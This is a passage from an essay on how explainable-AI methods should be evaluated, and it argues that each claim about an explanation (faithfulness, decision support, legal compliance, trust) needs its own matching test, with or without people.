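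Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give a better-known and much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 explainable AI papers they found in a database search, they counted 128 (0.7%) that tested explanations on people. This is almost certainly too low, because they looked for human testing only in papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their list left out "user study", perhaps the most common name for such a test.

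Of the 237 on-topic papers Suh and colleagues found that contained these phrases, 109 had not tested their explanations on people. Some of these researchers argued that their method was explainable by design, and others had only used data from people to train it. Many of the researchers who did run a test just asked participants whether they found the system explainable.

### What people want explanations for

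Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Twenty (58.8%) named increasing trust as a goal, and the same number named understanding patterns in data. Eighteen wanted to debug or improve a model, and only three (8.8%) mentioned compliance with regulations.

When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, only four survey respondents mentioned a user study. So at least 16 of the 20 who wanted trust didn't report one, although some may have measured trust separately. Fifteen of the 34 didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 thought explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

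The sample is too small and unusual to show what companies want. About 71% of the respondents worked at universities and 18% in industry, and people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer. A bank's compliance staff would probably have put regulation much higher. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with people from industry and academia, in which most motives concerned justifying a model's outputs. That category includes both building trust and complying with legislation.

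### A test for each claim

If the duty to provide evidence comes from the claim, each claim needs its own test. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed this rule in 2017, when they wrote that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". They described three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do the real task. For a diagnostic tool, doctors diagnose patients, and researchers also compare the tool's explanations with ones that people have written.
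- **Human-grounded:** people do a simpler task that keeps the essentials of the real one. For example, lay people see an explanation and an input, and predict what the model will do.
- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. Researchers use a measurable stand-in for a good explanation, such as how few inputs it mentions, ideally after other experiments have shown that the stand-in matters to people.

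The third level is not simply the model-centred view. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a person can understand, so even a test without people is an indirect measure of understanding. An explanation that mentions only two inputs does well on brevity even if both are the wrong ones. Their levels also don't cover legal duties. We can still apply their rule to the four claims that researchers and suppliers make most often:

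| Claim about the explanation | Test that fits the claim | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| It describes the model | State exactly what the explanation means, then change the model's inputs or internal values and check the result | Experts find it convincing |
| It helps a decision | Give the intended users the same advice with and without the explanation, and compare their decisions when the advice is right and when it is wrong | It is faithful, or users do better than with no AI |
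| It meets a legal duty | Check it against the particular law; for automated decisions in the EU, it must be true of the procedure used and intelligible to the person affected | Customers like it, or the software produces a compliance report |
| It earns trust | Check whether people's trust rises and falls with the quality of the system, and compare the explanation with an empty one | People report more trust |

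The explanation gives 14 points to the invented patient's admissions. A researcher who publishes a faster way to calculate such numbers needs only the test in the first row. A supplier who tells the hospital that the numbers will help doctors decide whom to send home needs the tests in both rows, because by showing "+14 for admissions" on a screen, the supplier is also making a claim about the model.

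The standard in the first row is demanding even for scientists who never mention users. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Position*, describe how claims about the inside of language models go further than the evidence. Suppose researchers can predict from a chatbot's internal values whether it will refuse a request. This shows that the values carry information about refusal. To show that the values affect refusal, the researchers have to change them and see whether the chatbot's behaviour changes. Even then, they have shown an effect only on the requests they tried, not that they have found the mechanism behind every refusal. So scientific research is exempt from tests on users, but its claims still have to match its evidence.

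### Can early research afford the tests?

A trial with doctors is expensive and slow, and few researchers with a new idea could pay for one. If every paper needed a trial, researchers might abandon good ideas before anyone could improve them. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that cost and delay are already part of why machine-learning researchers run so few user studies.

The standard in the table doesn't require such trials from everyone. An early paper can claim that its explanations describe the model, test that claim, and leave open whether they are useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed tests without people when a method was immature or an experiment on people would be unethical. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) make similar allowances for machine learning in general. Authors choose a type of contribution, and reviewers judge the paper accordingly. A theoretical paper needs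 no experiments, while a paper inspired by a particular use should use methods and measures that suit that use. Another type covers very original ideas that are too broad to validate in one paper, though they still need strong support.

Researchers can also look for cheaper tests. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest using automated measures once researchers have checked them against people's performance on a particular task. If explanations that score well on a measure consistently help radiologists find errors, developers could use that measure to choose which explanations to test in the next trial. But the link has to hold for the people who will use the explanations, since doctors and lay people can respond differently, as they did in the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues.

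Cost is a weaker excuse for not testing older methods with users. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017, and companies have sold products based on such methods for years. A supplier that can afford to market an explanation to hospitals can probably afford to test it with some of their doctors.

### Can researchers escape by claiming less?

If a researcher's duties come from the claims in a paper, the researcher can avoid a duty by deleting a sentence. Suppose a new draft of the heat-map paper leaves out every mention of doctors and trust. The research is unchanged, and a company can still build the heat map into a product for hospitals.

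The deletion would still be an improvement. A supplier could no longer cite the paper as evidence that the heat map helps doctors, and a hospital would be more likely to notice that nobody had tested whether it does. Claiming less also makes it harder for researchers to win funding and readers, because the promise of better medicine helps attract both.

One way to close the loophole is to require more of every paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for whether a paper defines its goal, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness, describes a real application, and evaluates the method with people in its intended setting. They admit that perhaps no paper meets all five criteria. The list is reasonable for a method that its inventors present as useful to doctors, but the last two items would be a waste of effort for a theorem about attributions.

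In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose that the field judge and reward work partly by whether it leads someone to make a useful decision they would not otherwise have made, such as correcting a model or overriding its output. They accept that some exploratory work will not do this immediately, because nobody can predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. They also want researchers to compare explanation methods with simpler alternatives, not just with each other. In one benchmark they cite, rewording a language model's instructions or training it further often changed its behaviour more effectively than methods based on interpreting it.

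This seems better than putting every duty on every paper. Orgad and colleagues argue that conferences accept new methods without asking for applications, while reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". If so, a researcher who tests an existing heat map method with doctors may find it harder to publish than one who invents a new method without testing it on anyone.

This division of labour also depends on someone later testing whether the explanations help. A chemist can leave testing on patients to others because regulators generally keep a new drug off the market until its maker has done that testing. No equally general safeguard applies to the market for explanations. In the United States, some clinical software can avoid FDA review partly because it provides explanations for its output. If researchers claim only that their explanations are faithful to the model, and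 suppliers treat this as proof that they are useful, the explanations may first be tested on patients, with nobody recording whether they helped.
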